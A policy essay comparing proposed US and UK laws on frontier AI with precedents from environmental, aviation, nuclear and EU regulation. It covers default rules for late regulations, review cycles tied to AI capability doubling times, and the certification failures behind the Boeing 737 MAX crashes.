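Under the American pause, delay costs the largest developers money, so they have a strong reason to help the department finish the rules quickly. They would also lobby for weak rules. Campaigners who want AI development to stop would have the opposite incentive, since they could extend the pause by challenging the rules in court. It's unclear whether the pause would return if a court struck the rules down after companies had resumed training, and the bill ought to specify this.

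The delay would also hurt others, such as a hospital that is waiting for a better diagnostic model and has no influence over the department's hiring. Developers abroad, and American developers working just below 10²⁵ operations, would gain time to catch up.

The threshold also weakens while the rules are pending. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. If the rules took four years, the average in the 2009 review, that gain would compound to a factor of 3⁴, or 81. A capability that takes 10²⁵ operations at the start would take about 1.2 × 10²³ by the end, far below the threshold. So a long pause would slow the leading companies without holding AI capabilities at their starting level.

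A president who opposed the law could also end the pause quickly by staffing the department and issuing rules that required almost nothing. The default pause creates a reason to finish the rules quickly but doesn't ensure that they are good.

### Do deadlines make regulators faster?

The simplest way to deal with slow rules is to put a deadline in the statute. Congress often does this, and agencies often miss the deadline. In 1985 the Environmental Law Institute and the Environmental and Energy Study Institute found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had met only 14% of its congressional deadlines. Financial regulators did better after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but three years on they had still missed 172 (62%) of the 279 rule-making deadlines that had passed, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

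A missed deadline can still speed up an agency, which might have taken even longer without one. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), by Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, used records of about two decades of federal rule-making and found that deadlines made agencies only modestly faster. The effect is hard to measure because Congress may set deadlines for urgent rules that agencies would have finished quickly anyway, or for difficult rules that it expects agencies to avoid.

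Deadlines also have drawbacks, because an agency can meet one by cutting short public comment or by taking staff off another rule that has no deadline. In the UK draft, self-reporting and whistleblowing have deadlines but the precautions, which are the centre of the regime, have none. A Home Office team with too few specialists would sensibly start with the rules that have deadlines and leave the precautions until later.

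### Can a court force the regulator to act?

American courts can "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". If an agency misses a statutory deadline, someone harmed by the delay can sue, and a judge can set a new schedule, but judges disagree about whether they have to set one. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many of these cases, weighs factors such as the harm from delay and the agency's other work. In 1991 it declined to order the Food and Drug Administration to speed up one overdue generic drug application, because other applicants would have waited longer.

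A court can tell the agency to make a rule but not what to put in it. The process is also slow. A year of litigation might end with an order to finish the rule in two more years, and the agency can then ask for an extension. By then, the AI models that prompted the lawsuit would be long out of date.

British courts have similar limits. Anyone with a sufficient interest can apply for judicial review, and a judge can declare that the minister has broken the law or order the minister to act. In 2015 the Supreme Court ordered the government to produce new air quality plans by the end of that year, in a case brought by the environmental law charity ClientEarth. But judges can decline to make such orders, and they often accept a minister's promise to finish soon.

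If an Act says that a minister "must" make regulations but sets no deadline, a court will normally expect them within a reasonable time. For the precautions in the UK draft, the minister could defend a delay by arguing that the science is unsettled and that the precautionary assessment needs more evidence. Both claims would be true, and a judge with no expertise in AI would probably hesitate to overrule the minister.

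Even a clear deadline may not lead to a court order. The Environment Act 2021 required the government to lay draft regulations on long-term environmental targets before Parliament by 31 October 2022. The government missed the deadline and published its targets in mid-December. The delay drew some criticism but had few other consequences, and a lawsuit would hardly have started before the targets were published.

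### The "hammer" in American hazardous waste law

By 1984 Congress had lost patience with the EPA, so it amended the hazardous waste law to ban companies from burying untreated waste unless the EPA had set treatment standards that the waste could meet. Congress divided the wastes into groups and gave the EPA a deadline for each. Under these provisions, known as "hammers", companies would not be allowed to bury the remaining wastes at all if the EPA missed the final deadline, in May 1990.

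Missing the earlier dates for two of the groups carried a milder penalty, known as the soft hammer. Companies could keep burying those wastes for the time being if they used better-built sites and certified that no practical treatment was available. The EPA missed the earlier dates for some of these wastes, but it met the final deadline of 8 May 1990, when the full ban was about to apply. It signed the last big set of standards that day.

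The EPA had been meeting 14% of its deadlines, so this was a remarkable change. The most likely explanation is that the hammer gave chemical companies a reason to want the rule on time. They would normally have been happy with a delay, but now a late rule could close down their means of disposal. The EPA also had a lot to lose, because it would have taken the blame.

The hammer got the rules written on time, but some were flawed. In 1992 a federal appeals court threw out parts of the final set, including standards that let companies dilute some wastes instead of treating them properly. The EPA had also used a power to give companies up to two more years where the country lacked enough treatment plants, which the hammer couldn't supply. A similar law for AI would have the same problem if it relied on evaluators or tests that didn't exist.

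### The airline pilot rule

In February 2009 a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The next year Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to raise the qualifications for airline pilots. Until then captains needed an airline transport pilot certificate, which takes 1,500 hours of flying, but a first officer, the second pilot, could start with a commercial licence, which takes about 250.

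The statute, signed on 1 August 2010, gave the FAA 180 days to propose a rule on qualifications and two years to finish it. By default, all airline pilots would need the full certificate after three years, "even if the Administrator fails to meet a deadline".

The FAA missed both deadlines by about a year, publishing its proposal in February 2012 and its final rule on 15 July 2013. But the final rule came out less than three weeks before the default applied, which suggests the default mattered more than the deadlines.

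The airlines and flying schools had good reason to want the rule. Congress had allowed the FAA to give pilots credit for academic training, and the final rule used this to let some first officers qualify with fewer hours: 750 for military pilots, 1,000 for pilots with a four-year aviation degree and 1,250 for those with a two-year degree. If the FAA had been late again, all of them would have needed 1,500 hours.

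This is probably the best model for a law on precursors. The default was strict, but airlines could keep flying under it, and it was clear enough for everyone to prepare. One weakness was that Congress had to choose a number. People still dispute whether 1,500 hours makes pilots safer than some other figure would, and the FAA could adjust the number only within the statute's limits. A default for AI would have to rely on a similarly crude measure, which would go out of date much faster.

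### Part 53 and new reactor designs

A late rule doesn't always need a harsh default. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote its main licensing rules for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs have to ask for exemptions from requirements that make no sense for them. In January 2019 Congress gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write a new set of rules, known as Part 53, that would suit any reactor technology.

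The NRC decided in 2020 to finish the rule three years early, by October 2024. Its staff then produced a draft of more than a thousand pages. Reactor companies complained that it was complicated and in some ways more demanding than the existing rules. In March 2024 the commissioners ordered large changes, including the removal of one of the draft's two licensing routes. By October 2024 the NRC had published only a proposed rule.

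The delay made licensing new designs more awkward, but nobody had to stop work, because the old rules still applied. In December 2023 the NRC used those rules to let Kairos Power build a small test reactor cooled by molten salt.

Congress could give Part 53 a generous deadline because existing rules already required a licence for every reactor. Neither superintelligence bill has an older licensing system to rely on while its rules are being written. The American bill's pause would serve as a temporary substitute. Under the UK draft, only the ban on superintelligence itself would apply in the meantime.

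### The EU's late standards

The EU set fixed start dates for the duties in its AI Act, then moved some of them. The Act came into force in August 2024, with different duties starting in different years. Companies were supposed to get detailed guidance before each start date.

For general-purpose models, this help was the Code of Practice. The Act required it to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the European Commission published it on 10 July, about ten weeks late. That left developers just over three weeks before their duties began on 2 August. Dozens of European companies had asked for a two-year pause, but the duties started on time. The Commission couldn't fine these developers until August 2026, however, which gave them a year to adjust. If the Code hadn't been ready by August 2025, the Act would have let the Commission write common rules itself.

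The technical standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were late. Companies needed them to know how to meet their duties, including how to test for accuracy. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but these bodies work by consensus among many companies and countries, and they were far from ready. Most of the duties were due to apply in August 2026, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them.

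The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). That was six days before the main duties would have started.

The delay was reasonable for a company that couldn't find out how to comply. But companies that had spent money preparing for August 2026 gained little from it, and those that had waited for a postponement may well wait again in 2027 because they got one this time.

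The EU's experience also shows that any default rule is limited because legislators can repeal it. The duties for general-purpose models fell on a few large developers, most of them American, while the duties for high-risk systems fell on thousands of companies across Europe. It's not surprising that the second group had more success in resisting its duties. The American pause would apply to only a few companies, but they are extremely rich and their investors would be losing money every day, so Congress would come under heavy pressure to end the pause early.

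### A default rule for the UK draft

Parliament could borrow from the pilot rule by putting a short list of default precautions in a schedule at the end of the Act. These might take effect twelve months after Royal Assent for anyone training a model above a set amount of compute, unless regulations had replaced them by then. The precautions would have to be simple: screening the training data for working attacks, keeping records of what the training rewards, running a hacking test at fixed intervals, and stopping training and notifying the Home Secretary if the score rises by more than a stated amount.

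The last item would matter most. It would be crude and would sometimes stop a harmless coding model, so developers would want the Home Secretary to replace it with something better. That would give them a reason to share data on which precautions work, which they might otherwise keep to themselves. But if the default were as severe as the American pause, it would attract the same pressure for repeal. Developers should dislike the default but be able to operate under it for several years, in case its replacement takes that long.

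Parliament would also need to stop a minister from replacing the default with empty regulations. It could require the first precautionary assessment to show that the new precautions protect at least as well as the default ones, and require a vote in both Houses before the default lapsed.

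## How would the rules be kept up to date?

A rule about AI starts to go out of date while officials are still drafting it, because they base it on the models they can test at the time. Even if the Home Secretary replaced a set of default precautions on schedule, the new set would soon need replacing too. How soon depends on how quickly models improve and how long the government takes to act.

### How stale does a rule get?

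Suppose a measure of capability doubles every *d* months. Officials took *L* months to make a rule, counting from when they gathered their evidence, and the rule has now stood for *T* months. Since they gathered the evidence, the measure has grown by a factor of:

2^((L + T) / d)

If *d* is 4, a rule that took six months to make and has stood for another six is a factor of 8 behind. A rule that took a year to make and has stood for two years is a factor of 512 behind. If the drafters of the second rule had in mind models that could finish a one-hour task, current models could finish a 512-hour task, which is about three months' work for one person.

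The time it takes to write a rule (*L*) and the time the rule stands before it is replaced (*T*) count equally, so faster drafting helps as much as more frequent review. If the doubling time *d* is four months, a regulator that tolerates fourfold growth, or two doublings, has eight months for both. A rule that takes six months to write must then be replaced after two months, while one that takes two months to write can stand for six.

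The best-known estimates of *d* come from METR, which gives models tasks that people have also attempted and rates each task by how long people took. METR (2026) puts the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's more recent *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, probably because progress was faster in the later years. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to machine-learning problems and found a doubling time of 4.8 months. On that measure, the length of tasks models could handle rose from about 24 minutes in June 2023 to about 38 hours in February 2026. According to PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025 that the doubling time for hacking was eight months.

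| Measure | Doubling time in months | Growth when L + T = 12 | Growth when L + T = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, recent | 4 | 8 | 512 |
| WeirdML | 4.8 | 5.7 | 181 |
| METR, 2019–2025 | 7 | 3.3 | 35 |
| AI Security Institute, hacking | 8 | 2.8 | 23 |

The estimates are fairly close for a total of 12 months, but for 36 months they are too far apart for 512 to serve as a forecast. The margin of error on the WeirdML figure alone, 3.8 to 5.8 months, gives a range of 74 to 711.

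The doubling time could also get shorter. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled, though METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. If *d* fell from 4 to 2, the factor of 8 would become 64. Some of the speed-up is probably in the four-month figure already, so halving it may count the same progress twice. Lifland and colleagues now all expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff sometime in 2027. If they're right, a law passed in 2027 with its first review two years later would be reviewed only after the event it was meant to prevent.

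### What the doubling times leave out

These measures mostly cover work that a computer can check. Companies train models on such work because it is easy to score, so progress there may be unusually fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added much longer tasks and some that need judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

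Few people have time to do the long tasks, so in its January 2026 update, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest would take. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap wouldn't affect the formula's result, which depends on growth and not on the starting level. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, which would make *d* longer for real work. A few months of data is only weak evidence about the trend.

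None of these measures covers persuasion or acquiring money in the real world, both of which are on the UK draft's list of precursor skills. Some rules need little updating. A whistleblowing channel works as well in its third year as in its first, and a limit set at a dangerous level of hacking ability still marks that level however many models pass it. Updates matter most for tests that have become too easy for models and for thresholds meant to identify frontier models.

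### Five ways to update a rule

If the statute fixes a review date, the review starts without anyone having to call for it, and nobody can lawfully stop it. But the minister or agency doing the review can usually decide to change nothing, so a review date guarantees at most that someone will reconsider the rules.

An expiry clause is stronger, because the rule lapses unless somebody renews it. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI that would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. An expiry clause favours opponents of a rule, who only have to prevent a vote. It's a poor fit for a ban on superintelligence, since the ban could lapse during an unrelated fight in Congress. Renewal can also become routine. In 2005 the UK Parliament made control orders for terrorism suspects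 subject to yearly renewal, then renewed them every year until it replaced them in 2011.

Legislators can instead let an agency change a threshold, and decide in the statute how easily they can block the change. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill makes blocking very easy, because the Energy Secretary could replace its definition of covered systems, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, only with the approval of Congress, according to Congress Docket. Another Senate bill, S. 4456, sets performance limits for AI chips. According to the text on GovInfo, the Commerce Department could start updating them 24 months after Congress receives a national AI strategy, so the original limits would stand for at least two years.

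A law can also refer to an outside technical standard, which a standards body then updates. American federal rules normally adopt one particular edition, so the agency has to amend the rule to adopt a new one. A British statute can refer to whichever edition is current. That is quicker, but it lets the standards body's members, many of whom work for the companies being regulated, change a legal duty without a vote in Parliament. ControlAI's draft does not rely on outside standards. California's SB 53 only requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks.

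Emergency powers are the fastest way to change what developers must do. Under section 29 of ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary can give a developer an emergency direction for up to six months, and can renew it by reviewing it and laying a statement of reasons before Parliament. Nobody has to approve the direction first. But each direction binds only one developer, so a problem shared by five companies would require five directions. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can order an urgent fix for every aircraft of a given type. To change the precautions for all AI developers, the Home Secretary would first need to lay a precautionary assessment before Parliament, even in an emergency.

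### Review cycles in AI laws and bills

| Law or bill | What has to happen | How often |
|---|---|---|
| UK draft bill | Home Secretary reviews the precautionary assessment | At least every 6 months, and whenever the precautions materially change |
| UK draft bill | Home Secretary reviews the register of chip suppliers | At least every 12 months |
| UK draft bill | Government tests its preparedness plans in an exercise | At least every 6 months |
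| UK draft bill | Home Secretary reviews the plans themselves | At least once a year, and after major developments |
| EU AI Act | Commission reviews the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | Every year |
| EU AI Act | Commission evaluates the whole Act | By August 2029, then every 4 years |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatory reassesses its own safety framework | At least every 12 months |
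| EU Code of Practice | Signatory updates the safety report on its most capable models | At least every 6 months, with some exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Department of Technology recommends changes to definitions | Every year, starting by January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Large developer reviews its own safety framework | At least once a year |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Secretary updates a plan for permanent AI oversight | At least once a year |

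The summary of the US ban bill from Sanders and Casar mentions no review interval.

The UK draft puts the assessment on a six-month cycle but sets no interval for updating the precautions, which are covered only by a duty to "keep such regulations under review". A minister could revise the assessment to say that a data filter no longer works and still leave the filter rule unchanged. Parliament could fix this by requiring new regulations within, say, three months of an assessment that finds the precautions inadequate.

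The list of precursor skills has no review date either. The Home Secretary may add to it but never has to consider doing so. The closest thing to a review is the annual international report, which must cover new accelerants and capabilities that are combining into something dangerous, but a minister could describe a fifth skill there without adding it to the list.

A smaller problem is that the first six-month period for the exercises begins when the plans "are published". Section 34 requires only that Parliament get a summary and that a few bodies, such as the Intelligence and Security Committee, get the full text, so the government could argue that it never published the plans and the period never began.

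### The EU's adjustable threshold

The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's compute thresholds when necessary to reflect advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block an amendment by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by three months. The Commission's power to amend the thresholds runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

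This is a sensible design, because the Commission can act without a new law and elected politicians keep a veto. But the top threshold is still 10²⁵ operations, as in the original Act. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it and cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, and the Act mentions both. The Commission can defend leaving the threshold unchanged by pointing out that the two partly cancel out.

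Evaluating the whole Act every four years is far too slow by itself to keep up with AI capabilities. If capabilities doubled every four months, they would grow by a factor of 4,096 between evaluations. The Code of Practice partly makes up for this because companies have to tell the EU's AI Office more often how their best models have changed. The Act sets no timetable for reviewing the Code itself, but asks the AI Office to encourage reviews "as appropriate".

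### How California gave up its power to update

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he argued that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". SB 53, the bill that replaced it, initially included a way to update its rules. Under the July 2025 version, the state's attorney general could redefine "large developer" by regulation by January 2027 and every year after that, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). If the attorney general missed the first date, the original threshold of 10²⁶ operations would stay in force until a new definition was ready.

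Under the bill, the attorney general had to consult companies and academics when using this power, and aim for a definition that was simple, that outsiders could verify, and that developers could apply before they began training. The definition could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier.

By September the bill no longer included the power, and the same committee's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists its removal among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology now assesses the definitions each year and sends recommendations to the Legislature. The first set is due by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

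Under the July version, one official could make a change alone. Now the department can only recommend one, and either chamber of the Legislature or the governor can block it. Suppose the department recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ this month, citing Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models fell below 10²⁶. If legislators agree and pass a bill in September 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028. Even if nobody objects, that adds a year to *L*, or another factor of 8 at a four-month doubling time.

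California's legislators had reason to want control of the definition, because it decides who has to obey the law. But they could have kept a veto over changes, as the EU did, without having to pass a new law for each one.

### The costs of frequent change

Frequent updates make it harder for developers to plan. Training a frontier model can take months, and if a new rule on data screening arrives halfway through, a developer may have to start again. To avoid much of this disruption, the rules in force when training starts could apply until it ends, except where the Home Secretary gives an emergency direction. New rules could also take effect on two set days a year, as British governments have often done with business regulations.

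Lobbying is harder to deal with, because every review gives companies another chance to weaken a rule. They can afford to send lawyers each time, while a small charity may stop taking part after a few consultations. Holding reviews less often wouldn't remove the pressure, since each one would matter more and companies would spend more on it. Limiting routine reviews to narrow questions, such as whether a test still distinguishes between models, would help by preventing companies from reopening the whole regime every six months.

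The regulator's workload is a serious objection to the UK draft in particular. Each year the government would have to review the assessment at least twice, review the supplier register and the preparedness plans once each, run two exercises, write an annual report and hold two international meetings of ministers. That is at least nine scheduled tasks, not counting lab inspections. Reviewing a precaution also requires people who understand hacking tests well, and the government needs those same people to run the tests.

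Overworked officials will tend to treat reviews as a formality, changing the date on last year's document and signing it. The draft makes this easy because the Home Secretary doesn't have to publish a review that changes nothing. It would be better to require the Home Secretary to publish the result of every review, with the latest measurements beside the ones the existing rule relied on. Officials could still leave the rule unchanged, but readers would be able to see if, for example, models had become eight times better at a task since it was set.

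Another option is to review the rules when AI capabilities change, as well as on a fixed schedule. PauseAI UK proposed this for a British cybersecurity bill that would require ministers to report on how the law was working at least every five years. It wanted reports at least every two years, plus an interim report whenever the AI Security Institute found that capabilities had advanced enough to meet published criteria. This would save work in quiet periods and let technical experts start a review that a minister might prefer to avoid. But the proposal allows 12 months for the interim report, which is too long if capabilities are doubling every four months. It also depends on tests that can still measure progress, and success rates on the institute's hardest cyber range no longer do.

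### Should loosening a rule be as easy as tightening it?

The UK draft is inconsistent about how its rules can be changed. The Home Secretary can add a chip supplier to the register without a parliamentary vote but needs the approval of both Houses to remove one. Adding a precursor capability requires a vote, and removing any of the four in the draft would take a new Act. The precautions, which matter more to developers than the register or the list of capabilities, can be tightened or relaxed without a vote.

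The argument for making rules harder to loosen than to tighten is that a rule that is too weak could do more harm than one that is too strict. A year under a weak rule might let a developer build something that nobody can switch off, while a year under an overly strict one would cost companies money and delay some useful products, possibly including medical ones. Lobbying also comes mainly from companies that want weaker rules, so there would be more pressure to loosen rules than to tighten them even if the procedure for both were the same.

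Rules that can only be tightened will accumulate mistakes. Some prescribed precautions will turn out to be useless, and a few could be harmful, such as a ban on keeping data needed for a better safety technique. Officials may also hesitate to introduce a precaution on early evidence if they know they can never withdraw it, yet a law on precursors depends on officials acting at that stage.

The best compromise is probably to make precautions faster to tighten than to loosen. The Home Secretary could tighten a precaution at once for all developers, but the change would lapse after six months unless Parliament confirmed it. Loosening one would need a vote in both Houses and a published explanation of why the risk had fallen or the precaution had failed. Replacing a method with one that an independent evaluator finds at least as protective shouldn't count as loosening, or developers would be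 stuck with whichever method the Home Office approved first.

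## What does aviation regulation show?

Aviation regulators continue to oversee an aircraft after they approve it. An American airliner needs four kinds of approval before it can carry paying passengers, and a fault found later can create new legal duties for every operator of that type. This system has a very good safety record. But the regulator also approved the Boeing 737 MAX after handing much of the checking to Boeing's own staff, and two of those planes crashed within five months of each other.

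### The four approvals

A manufacturer first applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which approves the design. The FAA decides which rules the design must meet and writes special conditions for features that existing rules don't cover. The manufacturer then drafts plans listing the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use to show that the design meets each rule. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the agency reviews these plans, inspects prototypes and oversees flight tests before it issues the certificate. Certifying a completely new airliner usually takes five to nine years.

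To build copies of the design, the manufacturer needs a production certificate, which involves an FAA audit of its factory and quality checks. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. A company with a production certificate can get one "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, because the FAA has already checked the design and the factory. The airline needs an operator certificate, which depends on its training, maintenance, manuals and management.

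If the FAA later finds a fault that other aircraft of the same type probably share, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect the aircraft, repair it or fly it differently, usually by a set date. The FAA normally invites comments first but can act at once in an emergency. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died, but the next day the FAA grounded about 171 similar aircraft until their owners had inspected them.

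### One in a billion

Aircraft parts sometimes fail, so the rules limit how often each kind of failure may happen. The manufacturer lists the possible failure conditions and ranks them by severity. The table gives the limits in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
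| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

No manufacturer could confirm the last figure by test flying. A thousand airliners that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate the rest. If each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is:

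10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

Multiplying the two sensors' failure probabilities gives one in ten billion, well within the limit. But if ice or a bad repair could disable both sensors, the multiplication is invalid and the true risk could be thousands of times higher. The FAA therefore counts any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that the failures are independent. With very few exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

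The one-in-a-billion figure itself comes from some rough estimates that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the allowed risk:

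10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from a higher accident rate, about four per million hours in the 1970s, and reaches the same figure by requiring an improvement on that rate. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed using it have proved acceptably safe, but warns against reading it as an accident forecast.

The method also leaves out crew errors, because the FAA doesn't think anyone can usefully calculate their probability. Engineers can't test complex software in every possible state, so the FAA instead accepts evidence that they developed and checked it rigorously.

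### Investigators and confidential reports

After a crash, the regulator may itself be partly to blame, so a separate body investigates. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it told the Senate that it doesn't set operating standards or certify anyone. The FAA has to respond to the NTSB's recommendations but can reject them. Under an international agreement, the country where an aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, and the country that designed and built it takes part. The stated purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

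Most mistakes don't end in a crash, and the people who make them have good reasons to stay quiet. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

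In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting system to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA can't use the reports to penalise people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. NASA has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is.

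### How much safer is flying, and why?

*Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a 39-fold improvement.

Fatal crashes are now so rare that the rate fluctuates from year to year. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of American and foreign aviation experts, put the five-year average at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. The airlines' trade body, IATA, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one per 5.8 million. In 2025, a collision over Washington killed 67 people and an Air India crash killed 260.

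Nobody has separated regulation's share of this improvement from everything else that changed. Jet engines are more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, simulators let pilots practise emergencies, and airlines lose customers after crashes. The causes often worked together. An engineer at a private company developed a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground, and a few airlines bought it voluntarily. After the TWA crash, the FAA got the device into the whole fleet by making it compulsory on large airliners, and American airliners flew into the ground much less often.

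Differences between countries also suggest that approving aircraft designs explains only part of aviation's safety record. Barnett and Reig Torra found that the risk of death was more than 30 times as high in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest, although airlines in both fly many of the same models. Weak oversight is probably one reason, but those countries also tend to have less money for airports, radar and training. It seems fair to give regulation a large share of the credit, though not a specific percentage.

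### How the 737 MAX won approval

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth model derived from it. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that updates an approved design mainly has to reassess the parts it changed and the areas those changes affect. Boeing fitted the MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so it added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

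Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested this in a simulator, where pilots had to respond when the tail surface that MCAS controls moved by itself. But Boeing didn't simulate a faulty sensor, which in the accidents also caused a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude. The classification assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds, repeated its simulator assessment, and left the classification unchanged.

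That choice determined how strict the requirements would be. A catastrophic rating would have made the allowed probability of failure 10,000 times lower, and the ban on single failures with catastrophic effects would have ruled out relying on one sensor. Boeing had evidence against its assumption about pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four Boeing representatives who knew about this had told the FAA.

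These representatives were Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to check compliance on its behalf. The FAA has long delegated work this way because it can't employ enough specialists to check everything itself. It has just over 1,300 certification staff for nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the FAA initially kept some of the MAX's 87 certification plans for itself. Three years later there were 91 plans, and it had delegated 79 of them. By the time it approved the aircraft in March 2017, it had delegated them all.

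Boeing paid these representatives' salaries, and 39% of those who answered an internal survey in 2016 said they perceived "undue pressure". In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and pilot training. One of the representatives agreed to this. In 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.

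### Two crashes and a directive between them

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX triggered MCAS soon after take-off from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots what to do if the tail surface moved by itself, but it didn't mention MCAS. In December, FAA staff estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

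On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killing 157 people and raising the total to 346. According to the NTSB, flight data suggest that the crew switched off electrical control of the tail surface, as the directive instructed, but the aircraft still tended to dive. They then apparently switched the electrical control back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The directive had arrived quickly, but it relied on the same assumption about pilots as the original approval. By then, the MAX's fatal crash rate was roughly ten times the world average.

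The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, following China, the EU and Canada, and kept it grounded for 20 months. In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2022) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue. The redesigned software compares both sensors.

### Was delegation to blame?

The House committee blamed "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to supervise. The international panel concluded that complying with every rule doesn't guarantee safety, because complex systems can interact in ways the rules don't anticipate. It took no position on whether delegation was a good idea. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the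 FAA had still seriously misunderstood MCAS.

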